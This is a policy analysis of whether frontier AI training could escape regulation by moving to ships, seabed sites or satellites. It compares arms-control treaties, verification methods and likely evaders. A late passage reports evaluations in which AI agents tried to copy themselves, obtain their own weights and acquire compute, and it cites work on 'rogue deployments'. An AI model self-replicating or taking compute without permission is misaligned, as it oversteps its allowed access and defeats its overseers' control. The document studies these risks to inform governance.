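A leading space power could protect its servers from most regional powers by placing them in orbit, but not from the other leading space powers. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* notes that drones hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran. An attacker would need an anti-satellite weapon to destroy the same servers in orbit. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have used missiles to destroy satellites, in each case their own.

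The design affects how easily an attacker could stop a training run. Shooting down one of 1,250 separate satellites would remove less than 0.1% of the chips. Google's proposed close formation would be much more fragile, because debris from one satellite could hit its neighbors. Starcloud's proposed station would be a single large target.

Attacking satellites with missiles would also endanger the attacker's own satellites. Russia's 2021 anti-satellite missile test produced more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. The Lowy Institute warns that an attack could threaten unrelated satellites for years.

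Jamming leaves no debris, but it would do little against satellites that exchange data by laser, and a training run can continue for days without contact with the ground. Hacking is more practical. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network without damaging the satellite. An attacker who gained access to a cluster's control system could stop the training or order the satellites to leave orbit.

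These dangers would do little to deter a company from evading regulation. A government that objected to an independent cluster could more easily act before launch or against the staff on the ground. The threat of attack is weakest when a launch power protects the operator, because attacking the satellites would then mean attacking that state's property and could start a war.

The risk of conflict grows if armed forces use the same satellites. The Lowy Institute proposes that governments agree before deployment on how the laws of war apply to orbital data centers, and that they treat purely civilian ones differently from those that support targeting or command. That distinction would be hard to apply, because a satellite running a language model could process a request from a student and, a second later, one from a targeting officer. An enemy could not reliably tell whether the satellite was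 supporting military operations.

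## Treaties that limited weapons at sea, in Antarctica and in space

Between 1959 and 1971, governments signed four treaties to keep certain weapons or weapons tests out of places that no state owns. The United States and the Soviet Union joined all four during the Cold War. An AI treaty could borrow much of their wording for chips at sea and in orbit, but it would need stronger verification than most of them have.

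| Treaty | What it bans | Parties | Verification | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions | 58 | inspection of any station at any time | no known military base |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | nuclear explosions in the air, in space and underwater | more than 120 | none in the treaty | superpowers stopped these tests; one unexplained flash in 1979 |
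| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV, 1967 | weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | 118 | none in orbit | no known breach; a suspected Russian plan |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond 12 miles | about 95 | observation, then inspection by agreement | no known breach |

### Antarctica: inspection at any time

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and most other governments do not recognize the claims. *The Antarctic Treaty* (UK Foreign Office, 1961) leaves that dispute unresolved but bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests south of 60° South. Under Article VII, the parties with a vote may send observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station and may inspect ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Observers remain under their own country's jurisdiction, so the government that runs a station cannot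 prosecute them for what they do as inspectors.

Of the Antarctic Treaty's 58 parties, 29 have a vote because they do substantial research in Antarctica, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. These voting parties use their right to inspect. Australia has carried out 12 inspections since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. The United States carried out its fifteenth in February 2020 and visited a Chinese site, according to HSToday. In January 2026 another American team inspected stations belonging to Australia, China, India and Russia, and the treaty's members welcomed the team's report in May, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Rival powers have thus accepted each other's inspectors for more than sixty years.

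The Antarctic Treaty would not ban a civilian AI cluster in Antarctica, but any voting party could inspect it at any time. A ship passing through Antarctic waters would be harder to inspect, because Article VI leaves every state's rights on the high seas unchanged.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty: no inspectors at all

The 1963 *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (UK Foreign Office, 1964) requires each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or underwater, at any place under its "jurisdiction or control", and it explicitly mentions the high seas. It also forbids a party to encourage or take part in such an explosion anywhere, so a party may not help a non-party conduct a test at sea.

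The treaty has no article on verification. The superpowers relied instead on their own aircraft, satellites and seismometers. This was reasonable because a nuclear explosion in the open is hard to hide, but an AI training run produces no comparable signal.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, though some of their underground tests leaked radioactive debris. France and China never signed the treaty and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel thought it was probably not a bomb, but many analysts suspect that Israel tested one, perhaps with help from South Africa. Both countries had joined the treaty. Nobody has proved who was responsible, and no state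 has been penalized.

### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It still allows some military uses of space, including ballistic missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes. The Soviet Union exploited this gap in 1969, when it deployed missiles that could send a warhead into space and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The US government did not consider this a violation.

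*Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes why the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has no inspectors. In July 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometers above the Pacific damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. President Kennedy asked a committee of defense, intelligence and diplomatic officials about banning nuclear weapons from space, and at first it unanimously recommended against a ban. The United States could not detect a warhead in orbit, and the officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about its secret spy satellites. Kennedy accepted an unverified ban anyway, because the Soviet Union was also wary of inspection and the alternative was no ban.

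The officials expected to revisit the question if space became crowded. One adviser thought 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be "a reason to worry". About 15,800 working satellites are now in orbit, according to an estimate cited in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026).

The access provisions in the FAA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* do little to fill the gap. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to visitors from other parties but does not cover satellites in orbit. Article X lets a state ask to observe another's launches, but both must agree on the terms.

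### The dispute over a Russian satellite

In February 2024 US officials announced that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. On April 24 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to affirm the duty to comply with Article IV and to call for further measures with provisions for verification. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*). Russia wanted a ban on all weapons in space, but its own draft failed that May with seven votes for and seven against (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*).

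The dispute returned in November 2026, when German news organizations reported intelligence warnings that Russia had stored a finished nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that the reports variously said Russia could launch it, intended to, or apparently planned to. Readers therefore cannot tell how confident the intelligence analysts were. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded" (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, sees no evidence that Russia is putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

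No neutral body has the authority to settle the question. According to the Secure World Foundation, experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 concluded that states could strengthen the ban, but probably through several layers of verification rather than a new treaty. Cotterell lists inspection before launch among the options. Porteous argues that sensors can now detect nuclear material from "significant distances". But the radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting satellite would probably have to fly very close.

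Orbital computing would be even harder to check from outside. Putting a warhead in orbit is itself a violation, but whether using a chip there violates a limit on training would depend on what it computes, which observers cannot tell from the satellite's appearance.

### The seabed: what to do about an unidentified installation

The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and structures built to store, test or launch them, on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from shore. Its text, in the nonproliferation group NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*, sets out how a suspicion can become an inspection:

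1. Any party may observe another's activities on the seabed, provided it does not interfere with them.
2. If it still has doubts, it consults the state responsible.
3. If that fails, it notifies all parties, and those concerned cooperate on further steps, which can include inspection.
4. If the doubts remain serious, it may take the matter to the Security Council.

Inspection in the third step requires agreement, so a state that is hiding something can delay it. The treaty has a separate procedure for a structure whose owner nobody can identify. The party with suspicions first asks the states of the region and other parties whether the structure is theirs. If none of them proves responsible, that party may inspect the structure on its own authority, after inviting the region's parties to join. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure for a platform on the high seas, where jurisdiction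 is unsettled.

The treaty also exempts coastal states from the ban within 12 miles of their own shores. An AI treaty should not copy this exemption, because the undersea clusters that Teague and colleagues consider most plausible would be in those waters.

### Duties that follow a state's people and machines

Each of the four treaties gave governments duties that applied to activities in the ocean, Antarctica or space, without needing to settle who owned those areas. For computing, the governments with these duties would include a ship's flag state and a satellite's state of registry.

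The treaties differ in how clearly they cover private companies. The Outer Space Treaty covers them explicitly. The Antarctic Treaty requires parties to make appropriate efforts to ensure that "no one" acts against its purposes. The Seabed Treaty does not mention companies. This mattered little for nuclear weapons, but the same omission would be a serious gap in a treaty on AI chips, because companies own most of them.

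The Security Council can also bind states that have not joined a treaty. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every UN member to pass laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But the United States and China, the states most able to put a large computing cluster in orbit, can each veto a resolution, as can Russia.

### Did the treaties ban only what nobody wanted?

One could object that these treaties prove little about AI because they banned things that few states wanted. AI computing earns money, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or help a doctor read an X-ray.

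The Seabed Treaty fits this objection well. Navies already had submarines, which can carry nuclear missiles and move to avoid attack, so they had little use for missiles fixed to the seabed. The superpowers also gave up little by accepting the ban on weapons in orbit, since they could reach any target with land-based missiles. If the reports about Sputnik-S are right, a state now wants a weapon that this ban prohibits.

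The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a better counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 100 nuclear devices in the atmosphere in 1962 alone, and their weapons designers valued the results. The two countries gave up atmospheric tests the following year, but they could still test underground, and together they carried out more than a thousand further tests that way.

This has a direct parallel in AI. A ban on frontier training at sea and in orbit would place little burden on most developers as long as they could train on land, where computing costs less. A worldwide ceiling on training would burden them much more. It would also make an offshore cluster more valuable to anyone willing to break the rules, so the ban at sea and in orbit would become harder to uphold just when states needed it.

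Antarctica shows that profit can undermine cooperation. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that China and Russia blocked the renewal of a conservation measure for krill, a small crustacean, and that the region then had its largest krill catch in decades. A 1991 protocol bans mining in Antarctica, but the ban becomes easier to change after 2048. OSW Centre for Eastern Studies' *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) suggests that China may then turn to minerals.

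The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer model for technology with civilian uses. Companies use some of the chemicals it covers to make plastics, medicines and pesticides, so the convention requires them to declare certain plants and accept routine inspections. Nearly every country has joined. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and no member has ever requested one of the short-notice "challenge" inspections that the convention allows at suspicious sites. The convention is therefore better evidence that a profitable industry can be inspected than that states will confront a member they suspect of cheating.

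### Stopping ships at sea

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying cargo from North Korea to Yemen, and found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. They could board it because it flew no flag, but the US government concluded that it had no legal right to seize the missiles, so it let the ship continue. In May 2003 President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which more than 100 governments have pledged to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. The PSI is a political commitment and creates no new right to board ships.

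The best-known success credited to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) came in October 2003, after American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was taking parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. At the German government's request, the owner sent the ship to an Italian port, where inspectors removed the parts. Libya gave up its nuclear program two months later, though it had already been negotiating, and officials have disagreed about whether the seizure was formally a PSI operation. The owner was based in a country whose government cooperated, so nobody had to board the ship by force on the high seas.

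The United States has also signed agreements with 11 flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, that speed up consent to board their ships. If an American warship suspects a Liberian-flagged ship, the US government asks Liberia for permission to board and may assume consent if Liberia doesn't reply within two hours. Liberia normally keeps jurisdiction over the ship and cargo but can waive it.

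The 2011 case of the *Light* showed both the value and the limits of such an agreement. The ship was sailing from North Korea toward Myanmar under the flag of Belize, and US officials suspected that it carried missile parts. Belize gave permission to board, but the captain refused, and the crew of the American destroyer did not board by force. After several days under watch, the ship returned to North Korea.

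A similar arrangement could apply to data center ships, but governments would have to amend the existing agreements, which do not mention AI chips. Boarding would also have to include the power to shut down the computers. Turning back a ship stops it from delivering missile parts, but it would not stop a cluster on board from training AI models on the way home. China has not joined the PSI, and boarding a Chinese-flagged ship without consent would risk armed conflict, even with agreements in place with other flag states such as Panama.

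### What proposed AI treaties do about distant chips

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the California and New York thresholds, and require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored site.

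At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 156 million seconds

A barge with 10,000 H100s would finish training in less than three days, so a navy that learned of it only after training began would probably arrive too late. Each satellite with 80 H100s would have five times the limit for an undeclared cluster.

The draft has no separate article on ships or satellites. It relies on tracking chips from the factory onward, so that any missing ones would prompt a search. Parties would look for covert sites by sharing intelligence, protecting whistleblowers and allowing challenge inspections. They would withhold chips from states that stayed out. The draft would allow "protective actions", from trade restrictions to force, against any state or group that appeared to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. MIRI's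 researchers justify these actions as self-defense, but a treaty cannot remove an outsider's rights under the UN Charter, and many governments would reject the claim that a training run counts as an armed attack.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, relies more on incentives. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Ansari notes that Belfield sees the American export controls as the beginning of this regime. To cover ships and satellites, the agency would have to certify the flag state or state of registry as well as the owner's home state. Otherwise a company in a certified country could buy chips legally and register its ship in a lenient one. The agreement would also be much weaker if an uncertified state could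 make enough of its own chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Lisa Thiergart explain the case for tracking chips. They expect secret data centers to be hard to find and distributed training to let many small sites work as one, but only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could begin with existing tools, counting chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report. Scher and Thiergart also warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

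One of their ideas could suit satellites especially well. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a small group of chips, such as 128, but only a slow connection to anything outside it. The group could still answer text requests but would struggle to exchange the data needed for a large training run. In the earlier DiLoCo example, the smallest exchange was about 50 gigabytes. At 10 megabits per second, it would take

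50 × 8,000 ÷ 10 = 40,000 seconds

or about 11 hours, after only 83 minutes of computing. The operator could exchange data less often, but the training would suffer. On land, someone could secretly install a faster cable. Doing the same to a thousand satellites after launch would require a thousand repair missions, so an inspection on the ground could have a lasting effect.

Inspections matter because more advanced tools are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

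### What a clause on sea and orbit would have to say

A treaty with a ceiling on training could cover ships, platforms and satellites by adapting rules that states have already accepted elsewhere. The clause would need at least these provisions:

- Each party prevents training above the ceiling at any place under its jurisdiction or control, on ships and satellites in its registers, and by its citizens and companies anywhere.
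- Chips may leave a party's port or launch site for use at sea or in orbit only after inspectors have counted them and recorded their owner. Ships or satellites that can train together count as one cluster.
- Each flag state agrees in advance to let inspectors board a suspected data center ship, with a deadline of a few hours for any objection.
- If a vessel is stateless, or nobody can identify the owner of a platform, any party may inspect it and shut down its computers.
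- No party may launch, supply, insure or buy services from an undeclared cluster, or let a declared one move to the register of a state outside the treaty.
- A technical agency decides whether the evidence justifies an inspection, so that a veto in the Security Council cannot prevent one.

The second provision would be most useful for satellites, because inspectors cannot visit them after launch. Inspectors could still visit a satellite's control center on the ground and compare the records there with their pre-launch count. Ships carrying chips as ordinary cargo would need an exemption, perhaps for hardware that is packed and unpowered.

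Government vessels would be harder to include. Under the law of the sea, a warship on the high seas is immune from the jurisdiction of every state except its own. Armed forces would also resist opening their satellites to foreign inspectors, for the same reason Kennedy's advisers did. If inspectors could not examine government ships and satellites before departure or launch, the clause would bind companies much more tightly than the governments that signed it.

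## Who could attempt frontier training outside regulation

A major state is the actor best able to train in secret, and a treaty that bound companies more tightly than governments would also leave it the most room. Four other kinds of actor might try: a small state that sells lenient rules, an AI company leaving its home country, a launch company with its own AI developer, and a private group, such as a billionaire, a volunteer network or a criminal gang. Any of them would need the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. Each could look for a cooperative country, rent computing or hide a site on land instead of going to sea or into orbit.

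How easily a data center on land can be hidden depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the dividing line at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Above that, a data center needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. In one sample, a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

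These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

### A major state evading a treaty

The United States and China already have enough chips on their territory for such a cluster. To use them secretly, a government would have to keep them out of the treaty's first count. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips it knows of. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could therefore have at most roughly a million chips, ten times the number needed here.

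A major state also has the money, the engineers and control of its own power grid. Its main weakness is that many people would know about the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that suppliers' records could expose a secret data center, because data centers contain many specialized parts besides chips. Other governments could not arrest the people in charge, but they could impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or start a rival training run.

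A hidden site on land is the best choice for this actor, as Teague and colleagues concluded when they compared it with the seabed. An undersea cluster would also be open to sabotage. Teague and colleagues cite the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which showed how hard it is to prove who carried out an attack on the seabed. A government could hardly complain in public about an attack on a secret cluster. Orbit is a poor hiding place because radar tracks every large satellite, and renting abroad would reveal the project to a foreign company.

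### A small state selling lenient rules

A small state could offer a developer a site on land or register its ships or satellites. Which of these it can offer may depend on its electricity supply. The Marshall Islands has one of the world's largest ship registries and could register a developer's ship, but it could not power a frontier training site on land because all its power plants together produce far less than 150 megawatts.

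A country with spare power would earn more from a data center on land than from one at sea, and the developer would get roads, technicians and courts. A ship's one real advantage for the developer is that it could leave and register in another country, whereas investors in Próspera had already built on land when Honduras voided its legal framework. The ship's owner would still have to find another country with lenient rules that would register it.

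The small state would have to import every chip, so the United States could stop the project by refusing export licenses. It could also threaten the rest of the state's registry business. Under American pressure, Panama has removed dozens of sanctioned tankers from its register since 2024, and a registry would probably value its standing with Washington more than the business of a single AI developer.

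### An AI company leaving its home country

The leading AI companies could easily afford an offshore cluster. It would cost about $5 billion, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in six or seven weeks. But a company that moved all its work to one such cluster would soon fall behind rivals with much larger sites on land, and many of its engineers would refuse to go.

Moving the hardware would do little to avoid the California and EU laws, which apply regardless of where it is. To escape them, the company would have to move its headquarters and give up both markets. If it was willing to do that, it could rent a data center in a cooperative country for roughly $129 million plus the provider's profit. Its former home government could respond by restricting its chip purchases or canceling its public contracts.

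For this company, renting compute in a cooperative country is much better than using a ship, and a ship is better than orbit. The company could start work sooner, and its staff could live nearby.

### A launch company with its own AI developer

SpaceX is the only company that could attempt frontier training in orbit without relying on an outside launcher. Moving training to orbit would do little to help it escape American law, however, because the US government has authority over its launches and staff. SpaceX also could not easily move abroad, because US arms-export rules cover rocket technology.

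Moving compute to orbit would give a US developer little extra protection from foreign governments. European inspectors cannot visit a satellite, but they already have no right to enter the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. Any training run that Washington allowed would go faster in Memphis than in orbit.

Canales expects SpaceX's Starmind license to lead to a pilot fleet at most, and notes that the FCC did not require a bond, which SpaceX would have forfeited if it missed its deadlines. SpaceX may still have good commercial reasons to build in orbit, such as avoiding the wait for power on land.

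### Billionaires, volunteers and criminals

A billionaire could pay for the hardware, but the order would attract attention. Juniewicz cites a $120 million order, placed through a broker, that was large enough for Nvidia to inspect the site. Hardware for 100,000 H100s would cost about 32 times as much. Renting would be cheaper, but the cloud provider would know who the customer was.

Volunteer networks have little money and operate in public. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that their largest training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models. The compute used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home,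 which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, was the largest volunteer computing project ever. At its peak speed, it would have taken about 100 days to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A secret network would have to buy its own chips. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled a well-funded developer that spreads its chips across sites too small to require registration under MIRI's draft treaty and has up to two years to finish training.

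| Training computation | Hardware cost in Rahman's model |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

The cost rises steeply because training becomes less efficient with more sites and small sites have too little memory for large models. Even the $3.8 billion network would produce a model no better than one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center. Rahman extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the figures are uncertain, and better methods could lower the cost.

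Rahman's proposed countermeasures include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining financial records, and requiring registration based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that adding the memory criterion would nearly double the cost of a secret network and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the project.

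Criminals have shown they can move large numbers of chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth, which Juniewicz equates to about 141,000 H100s. But smugglers make money by selling chips quickly, and training a model would tie the chips up for months. Ransomware gangs worldwide collected only a little over $1 billion in 2023. Stealing a finished model would be far cheaper for criminals than training one.

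None of these groups would gain much from putting computers at sea or in orbit. A billionaire would do better in a cooperative country, volunteers already have their computers at home, and criminals would want inconspicuous buildings.

### The five compared

| | Major state | Small state | AI company | Launch company | Private group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | already on its territory | imported | bought or rented openly | bought openly | bought, donated or smuggled |
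| Power | own grid | often too little | rented with the site | sunlight in orbit | rented site or many small ones |
| Site | hidden on land | land or a flag | cooperative country | land or orbit | rented or scattered |
| Communications | state networks | foreign cables and satellites | commercial networks | own laser and radio links | ordinary internet |
| Money | ample | needs a developer | ample for the leaders | ample | ample only for billionaires |
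| Staff | can recruit or assign them | mostly foreign | has them, but many would stay behind | has them | hard to recruit secretly |
| Visibility | low if well hidden | high | high | satellites visible, work hidden | high for large purchases, low for small sites |
| Likely response | sanctions, sabotage, a rival program | chip refusals, pressure on its registry | lost markets and chip supplies | orders to staff, grounded rockets | arrests, frozen accounts |
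| Best option | hidden site on land | hosting on land, if it has power | rented computing in a cooperative country | land for speed, orbit for later growth | rented computing or small sites |

A major state has the best chance of training a frontier model outside regulation. An AI company hosted by a willing country comes second, and a small state could take part mainly by hosting such a company. SpaceX has greater technical means than most AI companies but comes third because it depends heavily on the US government. A billionaire is fourth, and volunteers and criminals are well behind. This ranking is a judgment that assumes the US government opposes the project. If the government supported the project, SpaceX would be working for a major state.

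### Scenario: barges under a lenient flag

Suppose an AI company has moved its headquarters to a lenient country and wants to train on five 30-megawatt barges. "Evidence" below means that something comparable has already happened, and "conjecture" means that it has not.

1. The company buys the chips. The US government can put it on the list of restricted buyers, Nvidia can turn down the order, and lenders can refuse to finance it. Evidence: these controls exist, and large companies regularly place orders of this size.
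2. A shipyard builds the barges and installs the servers. The yard's government can halt the work, and a classification society can withhold its certificate. Partly evidence: Offshore Engineer's *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium’s 30MW Floating Data Center* (2026) reports approval in principle for a concept of the right size, and Chernicoff (2026), in *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale*, describes concepts of up to 200 megawatts. Nobody has built an AI cluster this large on barges.
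3. The lenient country registers the barges. It can refuse or later cancel the registration, and larger countries can press it to do so. Evidence: shipowners already choose registries this way, and Panama has removed ships under pressure.
4. Tugs take the barges beyond the 200-mile zone. Port officials can detain them, and insurers can refuse to cover the trip. Much of the high seas is deeper than the 2,900 meters or so at which oil companies have moored production vessels, so the barges might need engines to hold their position. Conjecture: no data center has worked there.
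5. The company trains its model for 29 days. The flag state can order it to stop or let a foreign navy board, and the company's new home country can act against its managers. Conjecture: nobody has trained a large model on a vessel in the open ocean.
6. The company sells access to the model. The EU can enforce its AI law against the product, and any government can block the service or payments to it. Evidence: governments already regulate foreign online services in these ways.

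Governments have many months to act during the first three steps, without needing a navy. Once training starts, they have only 29 days, about half the time Italy took to seize Rose Island. A company faces regulation again at the last step if it wants customers, but not if it wants the model only for its own use.

By the third step of the scenario, the company has already found a country willing to shelter it. If that country has 150 megawatts to spare, using barges instead of building on land would only add cost and risk.

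### Scenario: a launch power leaves a treaty

Suppose the United States and China have joined a treaty like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and one of them decides to leave and train a frontier model in orbit.

1. The government gives notice that it is withdrawing. Its legislature or courts might object, and allies might talk it out of leaving. Evidence: the United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after six months' notice.
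2. It takes chips out of the monitored data centers. Inspectors can report this but cannot stop it by force. Other members can cut off new chips and manufacturing equipment. Conjecture: no such treaty exists.
3. Its factories build about 1,250 computing satellites. Foreign suppliers can withhold parts. Partly evidence: SpaceX already mass-produces satellites, but not ones full of AI chips.
4. Its rockets launch them. Only the government itself can easily stop this, because it controls the launch sites. Partly evidence: the United States could finish within months if Starship flew as often as regulators have cleared, which it has yet to do. China would need at least a decade at its 2025 rate.
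5. The satellites train the model. A rival could hack the control system or attack the satellites, at the risk of war. Conjecture: nobody has trained a large model in orbit.

The rival would have months of warning, and could spend them preparing its own training run on land. It would probably finish first.

The departing power could also train on land. After withdrawal it would no longer have to admit inspectors, and the largest of its existing data centers could finish the run in days, before the first satellites were ready. Orbit makes more sense if the government fears attacks on its data centers, since 1,250 scattered satellites would be difficult to destroy, although a rival could see them all.

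It would be more worrying if a country put a large commercial constellation in orbit while it was still a member and then left. Inspectors could not remove the chips, though they would know how many there were if they had counted them before launch. Canales expects a pilot fleet, which suggests that this is not an immediate concern.

### Running a copied model

Someone who already has a model needs much less hardware to run it than its developer needed to train it. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each:

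1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

Holding the model in memory would require at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That would leave only 40 gigabytes for the model's working memory, so two standard servers with 16 chips in total would be more practical. The chips would cost $480,000 at $30,000 each, and the servers would draw about 24 kilowatts.

Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. At 40% utilization, the 16 chips could produce at most

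16 × 4 × 10^14 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 3,200 tokens a second

That is about 276,000 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each. The real number would be lower because chips also spend time moving data, although many models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token. A public service giving 100 million such answers a day would need about 5,800 chips. It would be much easier to find than the two servers, and a government could block its customers and payments.

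The two servers could go almost anywhere, so there is no reason to put them at sea or in orbit. Even MIRI's stricter draft would not require their owner to register them, because together they have exactly the 16 H100s and 1,280 gigabytes of memory it allows without registration. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft's 10^23 FLOP ceiling for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in about six months.

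Controls on large clusters cannot stop the use of a model once someone has copied it, so it is better to prevent the copying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests strong security to keep a model's weights (its parameters) inside a monitored data center. This does not protect against the use of models whose developers have published the weights.

An AI system might also acquire computing without anyone's permission. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether agents can obtain their own weights, copy themselves onto other machines and get the money or computing they need. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the institute measured a rise in this capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. Agents have tried to copy themselves in other controlled tests, usually after researchers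 set up conditions that encouraged it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that agents have trouble using banks because they have no legal identity, so they would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. Buying a ship or a rocket launch would then be very difficult, and renting or hacking servers would be easier. The closest source of computing is the developer's own data center. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of agents running without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it calls "rogue deployments".

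### What would change the ranking

Falling compute needs would help private groups most. By Rahman's figures, the hardware cost of a secret network able to match today's 10^26 FLOP models would fall from $3.8 billion to $31 million in about 15 months if efficiency rose sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it rose threefold. Both estimates assume the new methods also work across many small sites. A billionaire or a rich criminal group could then match today's leading models, though not the leading models of that time.

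This would also make the sea and orbit less attractive, because operators have less reason to leave land if a cluster fits in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden sites to fail first as clusters shrink. Tracking new chips from the factory should remain effective for longer, since it does not depend on a site's size.

Cheaper launch would make orbital training more practical for SpaceX and the US government, but it would not reduce the government's control over the company. The ranking would change more if a second country developed a large reusable rocket and sold launches to anyone. An AI company or a billionaire could then choose which country to launch from.

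Chips made without American technology would help small states and companies that the United States had cut off, though China could attach its own conditions to exports. They would also complicate a treaty, because inspectors would have to count chips at Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

| Change | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|
| Falling compute needs | a volunteer network passes 10^25 FLOP; a developer with a few thousand chips matches a leading model within months; leading companies report smaller training runs |
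| Cheaper launch | SpaceX reflies Starship's upper stage within days; it publishes a price below $250 per kilogram; regulators clear far more than 145 launches a year; another country recovers both stages of a heavy rocket |
| Training in orbit | a group of satellites trains one model together; SpaceX's twice-yearly reports show hundreds of computing satellites in service |
| Non-US chips | China ends its memory shortage; Huawei exports clusters of 10,000 chips or more; a developer trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips |
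| Training at sea | a shipyard installs AI servers and more than 100 megawatts of generators on a vessel with no port contract; a registry advertises exemption from AI rules |

Several of these signs would have innocent explanations. A shipyard might be building a floating data center for a city with little land, and Huawei might be supplying a foreign telephone company. Regulators would learn more by finding out who bought the chips and whether the buyer would let inspectors count them.
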